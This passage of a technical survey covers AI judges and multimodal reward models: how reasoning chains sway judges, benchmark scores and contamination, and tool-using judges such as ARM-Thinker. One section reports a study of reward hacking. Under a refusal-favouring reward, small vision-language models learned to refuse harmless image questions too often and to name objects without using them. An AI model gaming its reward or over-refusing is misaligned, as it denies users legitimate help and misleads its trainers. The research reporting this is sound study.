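A judge is sometimes right to be swayed by an explanation. Sound reasoning makes an answer more likely to be right, and a flawed step can reveal an error that isn't visible in the answer alone. JUPE's plain explanations are a special case. GPT-5.4 mini defended right and wrong answers alike, so the presence of a defence is not evidence for the answer, though its quality might be. A chain of thought is more natural evidence. If judges had used it well, they would have accepted more right answers without accepting so many more wrong ones.

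*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) argues that strong judges can use the reasoning behind an answer to judge it more accurately. The study showed text-only judges answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, accepted 57.8% of answers without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, although only 23.2% of the answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more selective when it saw the reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

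Claude's accuracy seems to have improved because it became stricter, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Since 77% of the answers were wrong, a judge could gain accuracy just by rejecting more. Claude's rejection of wrong answers rose from 71% to 92%, but its rejection of right answers rose from 9% to 44%. Its signal detection sensitivity ($d'$) fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. DeepSeek-V3.1, the other strong judge whose accuracy improved on this dataset, shows much the same pattern.

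JUPE's reliance on one model to write the explanations is a smaller concern. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations instead of GPT-5.4 mini, rejections of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points, almost the same drop as with GPT-5.4 mini, and Grok 4.6 wrote the explanations for the everyday scenes. The way questions were filtered matters more for the absolute rejection rates. The main set contains only questions that GPT-5.4 could answer with extended reasoning and that were hard enough for GPT-5.4 mini to get more than half of them wrong, so a judge's rejection rate on ordinary questions could be quite different. Four people checked a sample of the reference labels and found about 7% wrong, but the labels are the same in every condition, so these errors cannot explain the drop in rejections.

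Longer explanations can also make judges reject correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five text judges audit restaurant recommendations, always showing them a customer review that exposed any error. When a detailed account of how the assistant had checked each requirement was added, the judges still caught nearly 100% of errors, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. The judges were told to verify claims against the reviews, and their most common reason for rejecting a correct recommendation was that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant reduced these rejections sharply, though three of the five judges still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer.

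## Reward models trained to judge without tools

Most of the judges described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Developers can instead train a VLM as a reward model, using thousands of labelled comparisons. The reward models in this section all judge without tools.

Training clearly makes a model of a given size a better judge. When Yang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to judge, it scored 64.7% on VL-RewardBench (averaging its three parts equally), 71.6% on Multimodal RewardBench and 73.5% on a smaller set of pairs called MM-RLHF-RewardBench. A reward model that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained from the same VLM in *DT2IT-MRM* scored 77.0%, 79.3% and 89.4%, respectively. Whether a small trained judge also beats much larger prompted models depends on the benchmark.

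### Five reward models from 2025

In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a scoring reward model of the same name from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a scoring layer. They left the image encoder unchanged and used the Bradley-Terry loss to train the rest on about 190,000 comparisons. GPT-4o rewrote the preferred responses that an earlier reward model had scored low or barely above the rejected ones.

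IXC-2.5-Reward also outputs only a number. Its preference labels came from GPT-4o and from programs that check answers.

MM-RLHF-Reward writes a critique of a response and then scores it, so it falls between a scoring and a generative reward model. Its developers trained it on human comparisons. Zhang and colleagues point out that its scores depend heavily on the quality of its critiques.

UnifiedReward and R1-Reward write their verdicts as text. UnifiedReward does so without extended reasoning, though a later version, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons at length first. R1-Reward writes an analysis and then names the better response. It was trained on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning.

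Zhang and colleagues compared these models with prompted ones on three benchmarks, rerunning some models themselves and taking the other scores from earlier papers.

| Judge | Kind | MM-RLHF-RewardBench (170 pairs) | VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs) | Multimodal RewardBench (4,711 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DT2IT-MRM | scoring | 89.4% | 83.5% | 79.3% |
| BaseReward | scoring | 91.8% | 82.2% | 72.8% |
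| Skywork-VL Reward | scoring | 65.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | scoring | 71.2% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | critique, then score | 82.0% | 50.2% | 67.1% |
| UnifiedReward | generative | 79.4% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| R1-Reward | generative | 47.65% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | prompted | 68.24% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted | 82.35% | 66.3% | 71.9% |

On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, MM-RLHF-Reward matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores well above GPT-5.2. But that benchmark comes from the same project as MM-RLHF-Reward and has only 170 pairs, so chance could move a score of 82% by about 6 points in either direction. On VL-RewardBench, MM-RLHF-Reward does no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both larger benchmarks.

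R1-Reward's developers reported scores of 71.4% on VL-RewardBench (averaging the parts equally) and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, but Zhang and colleagues got 46.6% and 53.0% when they reran it. They found that the original test always showed the preferred response first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have done well. In the rerun, R1-Reward also often fell into repetitive loops that left no readable verdict, which may explain part of the drop. Yang and colleagues still use the developers' figures for three of the six benchmarks in their comparison, which gives R1-Reward an average of 66.5%. With the rerun figures, the average would be about 52%.

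BaseReward and DT2IT-MRM have overtaken all five models on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench. It is uncertain which of the two is better on VL-RewardBench. BaseReward's developers report 82.2% overall, but their scores for the benchmark's three parts average about 86% when weighted by the number of pairs. Zhang and colleagues noticed the inconsistency but could not rerun the model because its developers have not released it.

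DT2IT-MRM also beats GPT-5.2 on all three benchmarks, but other prompted models score closer to it. Yang and colleagues measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, above DT2IT-MRM's 79.3%, although the two teams may have run the benchmark differently.

### Why the order changes between benchmarks

A reward model tends to do best on a benchmark that shares a source with its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on different datasets of equal size. A model trained on 50,000 pairs from the MM-RLHF project scored 94.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, similar to MM-RLHF-Reward's results. A model trained on 50,000 of Zhang and colleagues' own pairs scored 77.1% on the first benchmark and 75.9% on the second.

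Some benchmark items appear in training sets. In their study of unsupervised reward models, Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the remaining pairs. An advantage of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the benchmark adds 4 or 5 points to the overall score. Skywork-VL Reward's training data includes RLAIF-V, so its score of 73.1% may be too high. Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples before training DT2IT-MRM.

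The ranking can even change within one benchmark, depending on how its parts are averaged. About 60% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench concern hallucination, where Skywork-VL Reward scores 80.0% and IXC-2.5-Reward 62.5%. On general requests, IXC-2.5-Reward leads 84.7% to 66.0%. Skywork-VL Reward is 7.3 points ahead overall if every pair counts equally, but IXC-2.5-Reward is 1 point ahead if the benchmark's three parts do.

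A judge can also score well on a category because of an irrelevant habit. On the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, Li and colleagues' scoring layer for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 99.8%, while the layer for the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. Length seems to explain the gap, since the smaller model's layer favoured short responses and the larger model's favoured long ones. The larger model scored higher on the five categories that Li and colleagues consider informative (65.8% to 60.2%), but lower overall.

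The same study directly compares a trained scoring layer with a prompt. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the layer scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o, although it had only a few thousand trainable parameters and used no human preference labels. But on Multimodal RewardBench 2, the layer averaged 59.9%, compared with 64.6% when the same VLM was prompted to write a verdict. Running the layer takes much less computation because it generates no text.

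Video benchmarks also differ in response length. According to *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026), two earlier benchmarks use responses averaging 133 and 104 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and run each comparison only once, which leaves position bias in the scores. Its own benchmark uses responses averaging 1,143 tokens and takes a majority vote. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on several tasks together to make it less dependent on one kind of test, and found that this also helped on tasks outside its training.

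### How DT2IT-MRM removes bias from preference data

If strong models wrote most of the preferred responses in a dataset and weak models wrote most of the rejected ones, a reward model can learn to recognise the strong models' style without checking the image. Labels can also carry the position bias of the judge that produced them. Zhang and colleagues designed a five-step procedure to reduce both problems:

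1. Collect questions about images, each with a reference answer.
2. For each question, pick one VLM at random from a pool and have it write all the candidate responses, so that they share a style.
3. Show GPT-5.2 the candidates together with the reference answer. It scores each from 0 to 10 on accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language, creativity and ethics, and sets a weight for each criterion. The overall score is the weighted average.
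4. If all the candidates are poor, have a proprietary model write a better one with the reference answer in view. If all are good, add noise to the image and have the original VLM answer again, which should produce worse responses in the same style.
5. Have GPT-5.2 score each candidate again on its own, and keep a pair only if both rounds of scoring favour the same response.

A model trained only on pairs from the joint scoring reached 76.1% over the three benchmarks combined. Step 4 raised this to 76.9% and step 5 to 78.7%, even though step 5 cut the data from 405,000 pairs to 337,000. Step 4 can bring back some of the style difference when a proprietary model writes the better response. Zhang and colleagues vary which model writes it, so that the reward model has no single style to learn.

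GPT-5.2 scored only 74.1% on the same combined measure when it judged by itself. A model trained largely on GPT-5.2's labels could do better partly because GPT-5.2 had the reference answer when it produced them and the procedure discarded inconsistent labels.

The researchers also reused 133,000 pairs in which people had chosen between two generated images. They gave the reward model both images in random order and trained it to score the true statement, such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2", above the false one. With 50,000 such pairs, accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 53.0% for an older method that treats the image as the input and its text prompt as the response.

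Adding five public preference datasets without checking them lowered combined accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore had several reward models vote on the labels and reversed the most doubtful ones. They kept the pairs where their own reward model's preference matched the label and had several VLMs relabel the rest, showing them each pair in both orders. They then retrained the reward model and repeated the process. The final model, trained on 929,000 pairs, reached 80.5%. The method could preserve the reward model's own mistakes, because the VLMs do not recheck wrong labels that match its preferences.

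DT2IT-MRM also helped choose the best of four responses, though the gain was much smaller for a strong model. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open questions about images, it raised InternVL2.5-8B's score from 51.2 to 61.4 but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 57.8 to 58.7. Skywork-VL Reward lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score to 54.9.

### Scoring several responses in one pass

An ordinary scoring reward model has to process the image or video again for every response. Yang and colleagues avoid this by putting the question, the image or video and all the responses into one sequence, with a special marker between responses. The model reads the sequence once, and a small network scores each response. Training minimises the loss

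$$\ell = -\log p_b, \qquad p_b = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1} + \cdots + e^{r_N}}$$

where $r_1$ to $r_N$ are the scores of the $N$ responses and $b$ is the response that people ranked first. The model assigns that response the probability $p_b$. With four equal scores it is 25%, for a loss of 1.39. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The model processes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it can compare them. The first response has none before it, so scores can depend on order. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to discourage this. A model that scores each response separately cannot have this problem.

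With four responses, the method was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring on video and about twice as fast on images. The gain is larger for video because the video takes up most of the input, and the model processes it once instead of four times.

The main model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 436,000 preference samples. It averaged 71.2% over six benchmarks, ahead of prompted GPT-5 at 69.5%. The lead comes from VL-RewardBench (82.2%, weighting its parts equally) and MM-RLHF-RewardBench (92.4%). On the other four benchmarks it averaged 63.2%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged between 66.6% and 67.5%. GPT-5 scored 87.1% on a set of image questions for which it had written some of the responses, so a preference for its own answers may have raised its score.

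Scoring responses together raised average accuracy, but it did not help on every benchmark. With joint and separate scorers trained on the same 73,000 samples, joint scoring raised the six-benchmark average from 54.0% to 64.8% for Molmo2-4B. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the average rose only from 63.0% to 65.1%, and separate scoring was more accurate on all three benchmarks of image pairs.

Video remained difficult. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 495 video questions, each with four responses, and their model picked the best response 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5 managed 50.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.3%, differences too small to rank the three. Noisy labels may partly explain why strong judges cluster near 50%. The human comparisons often contradicted one another (for example, A was preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), and the researchers had to discard about 22% of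 the aggregated preferences to obtain a consistent ranking.

### MJ1 checks claims against written observations

MJ1, the small trained judge from Kumar and colleagues, is a generative reward model that follows a fixed sequence:

1. Observation: describe the images in the prompt and in each response.
2. Claims: list the checkable claims each response makes.
3. Verification: mark each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the observations.
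4. Evaluation: compare the responses on criteria for the task, such as whether an edit left the background alone.
5. Score: give each response a whole number from 1 to 10, with no ties.

VLMs attend less to an image as they write more text, so a verdict at the end of a long analysis may depend little on the image. For this reason, the model describes the images first.

Kumar and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. They trained it on example analyses and then by GRPO, with the reward

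$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{cons}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ gives up to 0.2 for following the required layout, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the model still favors the same response after responses A and B are swapped. The researchers swap them in the input and in the model's own observations, claims and verification, then delete the evaluation and scores and have the model write those two stages again. Before they added this reward, the model chose response A about twice as often as response B, although each was the correct choice equally often. Afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often.

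The swap tests whether the scores follow the written verification, but not whether the observations are true. If the model describes a red car as blue, the mistake stays in the text after the swap, and the verdict can still follow from it. Under Kumar and colleagues' definition of the reward, a wrong verdict that survives the swap also earns as much as a correct one that doesn't survive it.

Prompting the original model to follow the five stages, without any training, helped a little. On 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on multimodal reasoning. Gains this small on 500 pairs could be partly chance. After training, MJ1 scored 78.1% and 76.4% on the full versions of these tasks, so most of the improvement came from training. Kumar and colleagues do not compare MJ1 with a version trained without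 the five stages or without the swap reward, so the contribution of each is unknown.

In another test, they gave the untrained model the real images, images shuffled between samples, or a blank grey square. Its verdicts stayed the same after the swap most often with real images and least often with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell close to chance with both shuffled and blank images. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a shuffled image is worse than a blank one because the model describes it correctly and then finds that the description contradicts the claims. The result supports the idea that consistency depends on the image, but it is weak evidence about MJ1 itself because they ran the test before training. In image editing, the images are also the responses being compared, so any judge should fail without them.

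MJ1 averaged 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. MJ1 scored higher on text-to-image (80.2% to 74.4%) and image editing (78.1% to 74.9%), and lower on interleaved generation (73.5% to 76.4%) and reasoning (76.4% to 79.5%). Its strengths match its training data, in which 50,000 of the 70,000 samples concern image generation or editing. Training without tools still added 18.5 points to the score of the model MJ1 started from.

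Kumar and colleagues argue that the swap reward encourages a judge to look at the image, but they state two caveats. The first is that using the image is enough to earn a high reward, but they cannot prove that it is necessary. A model might learn to write coherent observations that ignore the image and still swap correctly, though they think this would be difficult. The second is that the reward adds no pressure to use the image unless the training data includes pairs that cannot be decided from the text alone.

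### Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer

A judge that checks only final answers will miss a response that misreads a graph but still reaches the right number. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* with M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 response pairs. For 738 of the pairs, they took questions that several models answered correctly and had a model insert one error into the reasoning without changing the answer. The judge has to prefer the original. Other pairs contain a correct and an incorrect response, in different combinations of length. The hardest group pairs a correct bare answer with a wrong response that includes full reasoning.

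| Judge | Image misread | Faulty logic | Minor slip | Bare correct answer against reasoned wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% | 2.7% |
| UnifiedReward | 83.5% | 87.4% | 77.4% | 5.2% |
| R1-Reward | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% | 4.4% |

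UnifiedReward is far better at finding planted errors than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general model that wasn't trained as a judge, is better than UnifiedReward at finding misread images and faulty logic. A reward model can therefore fall behind newer general models just because its base model is old.

Strong judges find these errors much more easily than GPT-5.4 found the ones planted in descriptions for blind users, partly because they see the unaltered version next to the altered one. An inserted misreading may also contradict the rest of the reasoning, which still leads to the right answer, so a judge could sometimes detect it from the text alone.

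The last column shows explanations swaying judges to an extreme degree, but the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. Chen and colleagues used questions for which none of their response-writing models had produced correct reasoning. A judge that also cannot solve the problem has some reason to trust the response that shows its work.

They then generated training data designed to remove the link between length and correctness. Their method, Judge-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible reasoning steps and explores the promising branches further. The search produces both correct and incorrect lines of reasoning, some short and some long. The researchers pair correct lines with incorrect ones in all four combinations of short and long, so the model can't use length to tell which is correct.

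| Qwen3-VL-8B | Pairs with different lengths | Planted errors | All of M-JudgeBench | VL-RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.7% | 84.1% | 50.8% | 63.9% |
| Trained on public preference data | 26.2% | 92.6% | 53.5% | 77.2% |
| Further trained with tree-search data | 44.5% | 92.1% | 62.4% | 80.8% |

The public data accounts for all the gain on planted errors. The last stage, which used reinforcement learning on 13,000 tree-search pairs and 16,000 public ones, mainly improved results on M-JudgeBench's length test. The training pairs closely resemble that test, so some of that gain may not carry over to other material. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench stayed between 65% and 66% throughout.

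### A VLM judge as part of the training reward

When Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B with their single-pass model as the reward, Molmo2-4B's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 92.4 to 97.0. With a reward model that scored responses separately, it fell from 92.4 to 91.6. GPT-4 graded the answers, so the improvement was at least measured by a judge other than the reward model.

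A reward can also rise while the responses get worse, which is called reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. Under a fixed rule that strongly rewarded refusals, the smallest model learned to refuse too much, and 42.6% of its responses counted as hacking. Adding a reward for using words from a reference answer lowered this to 25.5%. Both rates come from training with rule-based rewards and no VLM judge.

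The researchers then tried rewarding answers for using the image. On the safety questions, a program checked whether the response mentioned items from a list of the image's contents. Hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 points across the four model sizes, including from 25.5% to 27.7% in the smallest, because a model can name objects without using them to answer. On questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-235B instead judged whether the image supported the response's main claims, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

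The VLM judge supplied only one term of that reward. It could add 1 point for a well-supported response or subtract 1 for an unsupported one, while matching the reference answer's words could add up to 3. The judge did not score refusals, which got 0 for this term, so a model could avoid the penalty by refusing.

Yao and colleagues conclude that image evidence helps only when it is checked reliably. That is plausible, but their comparison changes both the task and the checking method, and a drop of 1.5 points is small. They also used Qwen3-VL-235B both as the judge during training and to measure hacking afterwards. If the trained model had learned to write claims that this judge wrongly accepts, the judge would probably have accepted them again when measuring hacking, and the measured hacking rate would still have gone down.

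## ARM-Thinker, a reward model trained to call tools

The reward models in the previous section can judge only from their input. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider this a basic weakness. They argue that a judge that reads everything once and then writes a verdict tends to hallucinate its reasons, makes too little use of the image and cannot check claims. Such a judge rewards fluent but unsupported answers and marks down short answers that the evidence supports.

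Their model, also called ARM-Thinker, has 7 billion parameters and judges in a loop. In each cycle it writes a thought about what it still needs to find out, calls one tool, and reads the result. When it needs nothing more, it gives a verdict. In the paper's example, a question about a zip code in a long document, ARM-Thinker uses a tool to retrieve pages and reaches the correct answer from them, while a baseline model gets it wrong.

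In another example from the paper, the question is which marketing channel led to the most conversions, according to a chart on page 16 of a document. One response gives Paid Search and the other gives Direct, which is correct. Both sound confident. A judge that cannot read page 16 has to choose by plausibility, and Paid Search is at least as plausible as Direct. ARM-Thinker can search the document for the chart, open the page and compare both responses with it.

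### Tools for images, documents and text

The image tool crops a region and returns it as a new picture. The model specifies a rectangle with coordinates from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, regardless of the image's size in pixels. The tool can also double the size of very small crops. If the model's call refers to an image that does not exist, the tool returns a list of those that do, and the model can try again.

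Two tools handle documents. One searches for pages that match a written query and returns up to five side by side in a single image. The other opens one page by its number. Both shrink each page to at most 1,120 pixels on its longer side. At that size, ten-point type on an A4 page would be about 13 pixels high, which is small but probably legible. The search tool shrinks the pages further if the combined image exceeds a size limit. It finds pages with CLIP, an older model designed to match images with short captions, so it may often miss the right page in a dense document.

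The remaining 19 tools are ordinary programs that check a written response against a formal requirement. They count words, sentences or paragraphs, look for required or forbidden phrases, and check details such as the number of decimal places. Each returns true or false. The model only has to choose the right check and fill in the limits, such as a minimum of 120 words and a maximum of 150.

In the text checks, the judge has all the evidence but may not be able to count it reliably. Cropping helps with details that are in the input but hard to read. The document tools handle a case between hard-to-read and missing evidence. The prompt for document tasks refers to a combined image with the pages laid out in rows. In a long document, each page would be tiny, so the deciding line is in the input but probably illegible.

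### Preference pairs and a supervised start

Ding and colleagues took preference pairs for general questions about images from LLaVA-Critic's training data, which involves no tools. To teach tool use, they used three datasets that mostly supply questions with correct answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a related but flawed response to each question, and the researchers dropped pairs whose responses were too similar.

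| Source | What it teaches | Supervised examples | Reinforcement learning examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Critic | general judging | about 40,000 | none |
| DeepEyes | cropping and zooming | about 4,000 | about 20,000 |
| MP-DocVQA | retrieving pages | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| MM-IFEngine | text checks | about 1,000 | none |

Training began with worked examples, which the researchers produced by having stronger VLMs judge the pairs inside the tool loop. They kept records with the right format, the right verdict and successful tool calls, and removed pairs that the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged correctly in all five attempts. They then fine-tuned the base model on the remaining records.

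This procedure contradicts a claim in *ARM-Thinker*, repeated in its supplement, that the model learned to call tools "without explicit tool-use supervision in its training data". About 6,000 of the 46,000 supervised examples come from the tool datasets, and Ding and colleagues say they included these to teach correct tool use, because VLMs are usually poor at calling new tools without practice. The claim would be more accurate for the reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model had to learn on its own which calls to make.

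The paper also contrasts ARM-Thinker with DeepEyes, an earlier model that answers questions by zooming into images. It describes DeepEyes as trained on demonstrations of tool use, but Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained the model by reinforcement learning from questions and answers alone, without supervised training first. They chose many of the questions because zooming into the right region made them solvable.

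### What the two rewards pay for

Both stages of reinforcement learning use GRPO, the method described earlier that scores each attempt relative to others at the same comparison. In the first stage, the reward ignores whether the verdict is correct:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = R_f + R_{\text{try}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{tool calls} > 0]$$

$R_f$ rewards the required format, so that a program can read the tool calls and the verdict. $R_{\text{try}}$ rewards at least one attempt to call a tool. Without such a term, models tend to abandon tools early. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) explains that while a model still uses a tool poorly, its attempts with the tool receive less reward on average than those without it, so rewarding accuracy alone trains the model to stop using the tool. $R_{\text{try}}$ is the same for one call as for ten, so it does not encourage long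 chains of calls.

The second stage adds a reward for the correct verdict, $R_a$, and a bonus, $R_{\text{succ}}$:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} R_f + R_{\text{try}} & \text{wrong verdict, at least one tool call} \\ R_f + R_a & \text{correct verdict, no successful tool call} \\ R_f + R_a + R_{\text{succ}} & \text{correct verdict, at least one successful tool call} \end{cases}$$

The formula omits a wrong verdict with no tool call, which presumably receives only $R_f$. $R_a$ keeps the model from calling tools for their own sake, provided it is well above $R_{\text{try}}$. Otherwise, calling a tool and then guessing would be rewarded nearly as much as judging correctly. Keeping $R_{\text{try}}$ for wrong verdicts encourages the model to keep trying tools on comparisons it cannot yet get right. $R_{\text{succ}}$ rewards a successful call more than a lucky or failed one, but only when the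 verdict is also correct.

$R_{\text{succ}}$ adds a bonus whenever a tool call runs successfully and the verdict is correct. Ding and colleagues describe it as extra credit for a tool that directly contributes to a correct verdict, but a needless crop on an easy question earns it too.

GRPO can make this incentive strong even if the bonus is tiny. Suppose every attempt at a comparison reaches the right verdict in the right format, and half of the attempts include a successful tool call. GRPO scores attempts relative to their group, so those with a successful call get +1 and the others get −1, whatever the size of $R_{\text{succ}}$. From such comparisons, the model can learn only to call a tool. The difficulty filter removes many of them before training, but more appear as the model improves.

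*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) describes a later reward that avoids this bias. The model answers in a mode with the zoom tool or in one without it. It receives the tool reward for a correct answer with a valid zoom in the first mode, and for a correct answer with no zoom in the second.

### Comparing three reward designs

Ding and colleagues compared their reward with two simpler ones. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the model made about 0.7 tool calls per item and finished at 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for any call raised the rate to about 1.15 calls per item and accuracy to 78.5%. Their reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls per item.

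The figures are too close to support their conclusions that tools are indispensable and that a fixed bonus leads to overuse. The two simpler rewards differ by one point of accuracy, and their rates of 1.12 and 1.15 calls per item are nearly the same. Both rates are also close to one call per item, which is what Qwen3-VL's developers saw when a single call was enough to earn the reward. An average of 1.12 could still reflect sensible variation, with no calls on some items and several on others, but the number of calls doesn't show whether each one was useful.

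Reward design mattered more in DeepEyes, where Zheng and colleagues had no supervised stage to establish the habit of zooming. Without a tool reward, their model soon stopped zooming and scored 53.4% on HR-Bench 4K, a test with very large images and small target objects. It scored 72.1% when every zoom earned a bonus and 75.1% when the bonus also required a correct answer. The absence of zooming cannot by itself explain the 53.4%, because the untrained model scored 68.8% and a version trained on the same data to reason only in text scored 75.4%.

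ARM-Thinker still made 0.7 tool calls per item when they earned no reward, probably because its training began with supervised worked examples. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* concludes that a model needs either worked examples or a tool reward to learn zooming, and ARM-Thinker's full training included both.

### ARMBench-VL

Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark, ARMBench-VL, because they considered existing reward benchmarks too simple to show the value of tools. In their view, those benchmarks test basic perception and reasoning, whereas on harder tasks a judge often cannot tell good responses from bad without tools. The benchmark has 1,499 items in three tracks:

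- Fine-grained perception (550 items): the judge picks the best of two or four responses about a small detail in a large image. The items come from V* Bench, a visual search test, and a similar source called VisualProbe.
- Long documents (460 items): the judge either chooses between two responses or accepts or rejects one. The evidence is on a particular page. The questions come from MMLongBench-Doc.
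- Instruction following (489 items): the judge decides whether one response meets a stated constraint. The material comes from MM-IFEval.

For the first two tracks, Qwen3-VL-235B expanded the known answer into a full response and wrote wrong responses of similar style and length. The researchers prompted it to write all of them confidently, without hinting which was correct. They then removed items in which a supposedly wrong response contained the right answer. They also turned some questions into requests for a description. For example, a question about the colour of a man's hat could become a request to describe the man in detail, with one description giving the wrong colour.

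In one perception item, the question is which animals appear as four yellow patterns on a dark red box. The correct response is fish and the wrong one is crabs. Both include general remarks about seafood packaging as justification. This is a good test of visual grounding because those remarks give the judge little help, so it has to find the box in the image. A zoom tool should help if the patterns are small.

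In the instruction track, by contrast, some items can be judged without the image. One asks for a story of 120 to 150 words about a conversation on a patio, and the judge has to decide whether the response meets the length limit. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) criticises MM-IFEval for this reason, giving an example in which a model satisfies the constraint without seeing the picture. A judge may do well on this track simply because it is good at choosing a word-counting program.

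The mix of formats also affects the baseline. Random guessing would score about 46% on the perception track, because 92 of its items have four responses, and 50% on the other two tracks, for an average of just under 49%. On the instruction track, a judge that gave every response the same verdict could score more than 50% if responses of one kind were more common.

### Results against judges without a tool loop

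| Judge | VL-RewardBench | RewardBench 2 (text only) | ARMBench-VL: perception | Instructions | Documents | ARMBench-VL average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARM-Thinker | 67.8% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 73.8% | 52.4% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 69.5% | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.9% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 50.6% |
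| UnifiedReward-7B | 66.1% | 45.1% | 52.0% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 50.1% | 47.1% | 51.8% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 46.1% |

ARM-Thinker scored higher than its base model on all three benchmarks, by 16.2 points on average. GPT-4o has a higher average than ARM-Thinker (64.9% to 64.0%), although Ding and colleagues write that ARM-Thinker surpasses it. ARM-Thinker leads GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench by 2.0 points and on ARMBench-VL by 1.3 points, but both leads are small enough to be chance.

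The document track is the most disappointing result for a judge that can call tools. Ding and colleagues write that the largest gains came on long documents and fine-grained perception, but in their table the gain on documents is the smallest of the three tracks (11.3 points) and the gain on instruction following is the largest (28.4). ARM-Thinker's 52.4% on documents is also indistinguishable from guessing, since chance alone could move a score on 460 items by 4 or 5 points. It trails GPT-4o by 6.3 points and is level with InternVL3.5-8B, a general VLM of about the same size. A tool that can fetch the missing page is evidently not enough if the search returns the wrong page or the model misreads the right one.

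The hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench relate most closely to the paper's criticism of existing judges. UnifiedReward, which has no tools, scored 78.4% on these pairs, compared with 72.0% for ARM-Thinker. UnifiedReward also led on general requests, 60.6% to 55.7%, while ARM-Thinker led on reasoning, 64.8% to 60.5%.

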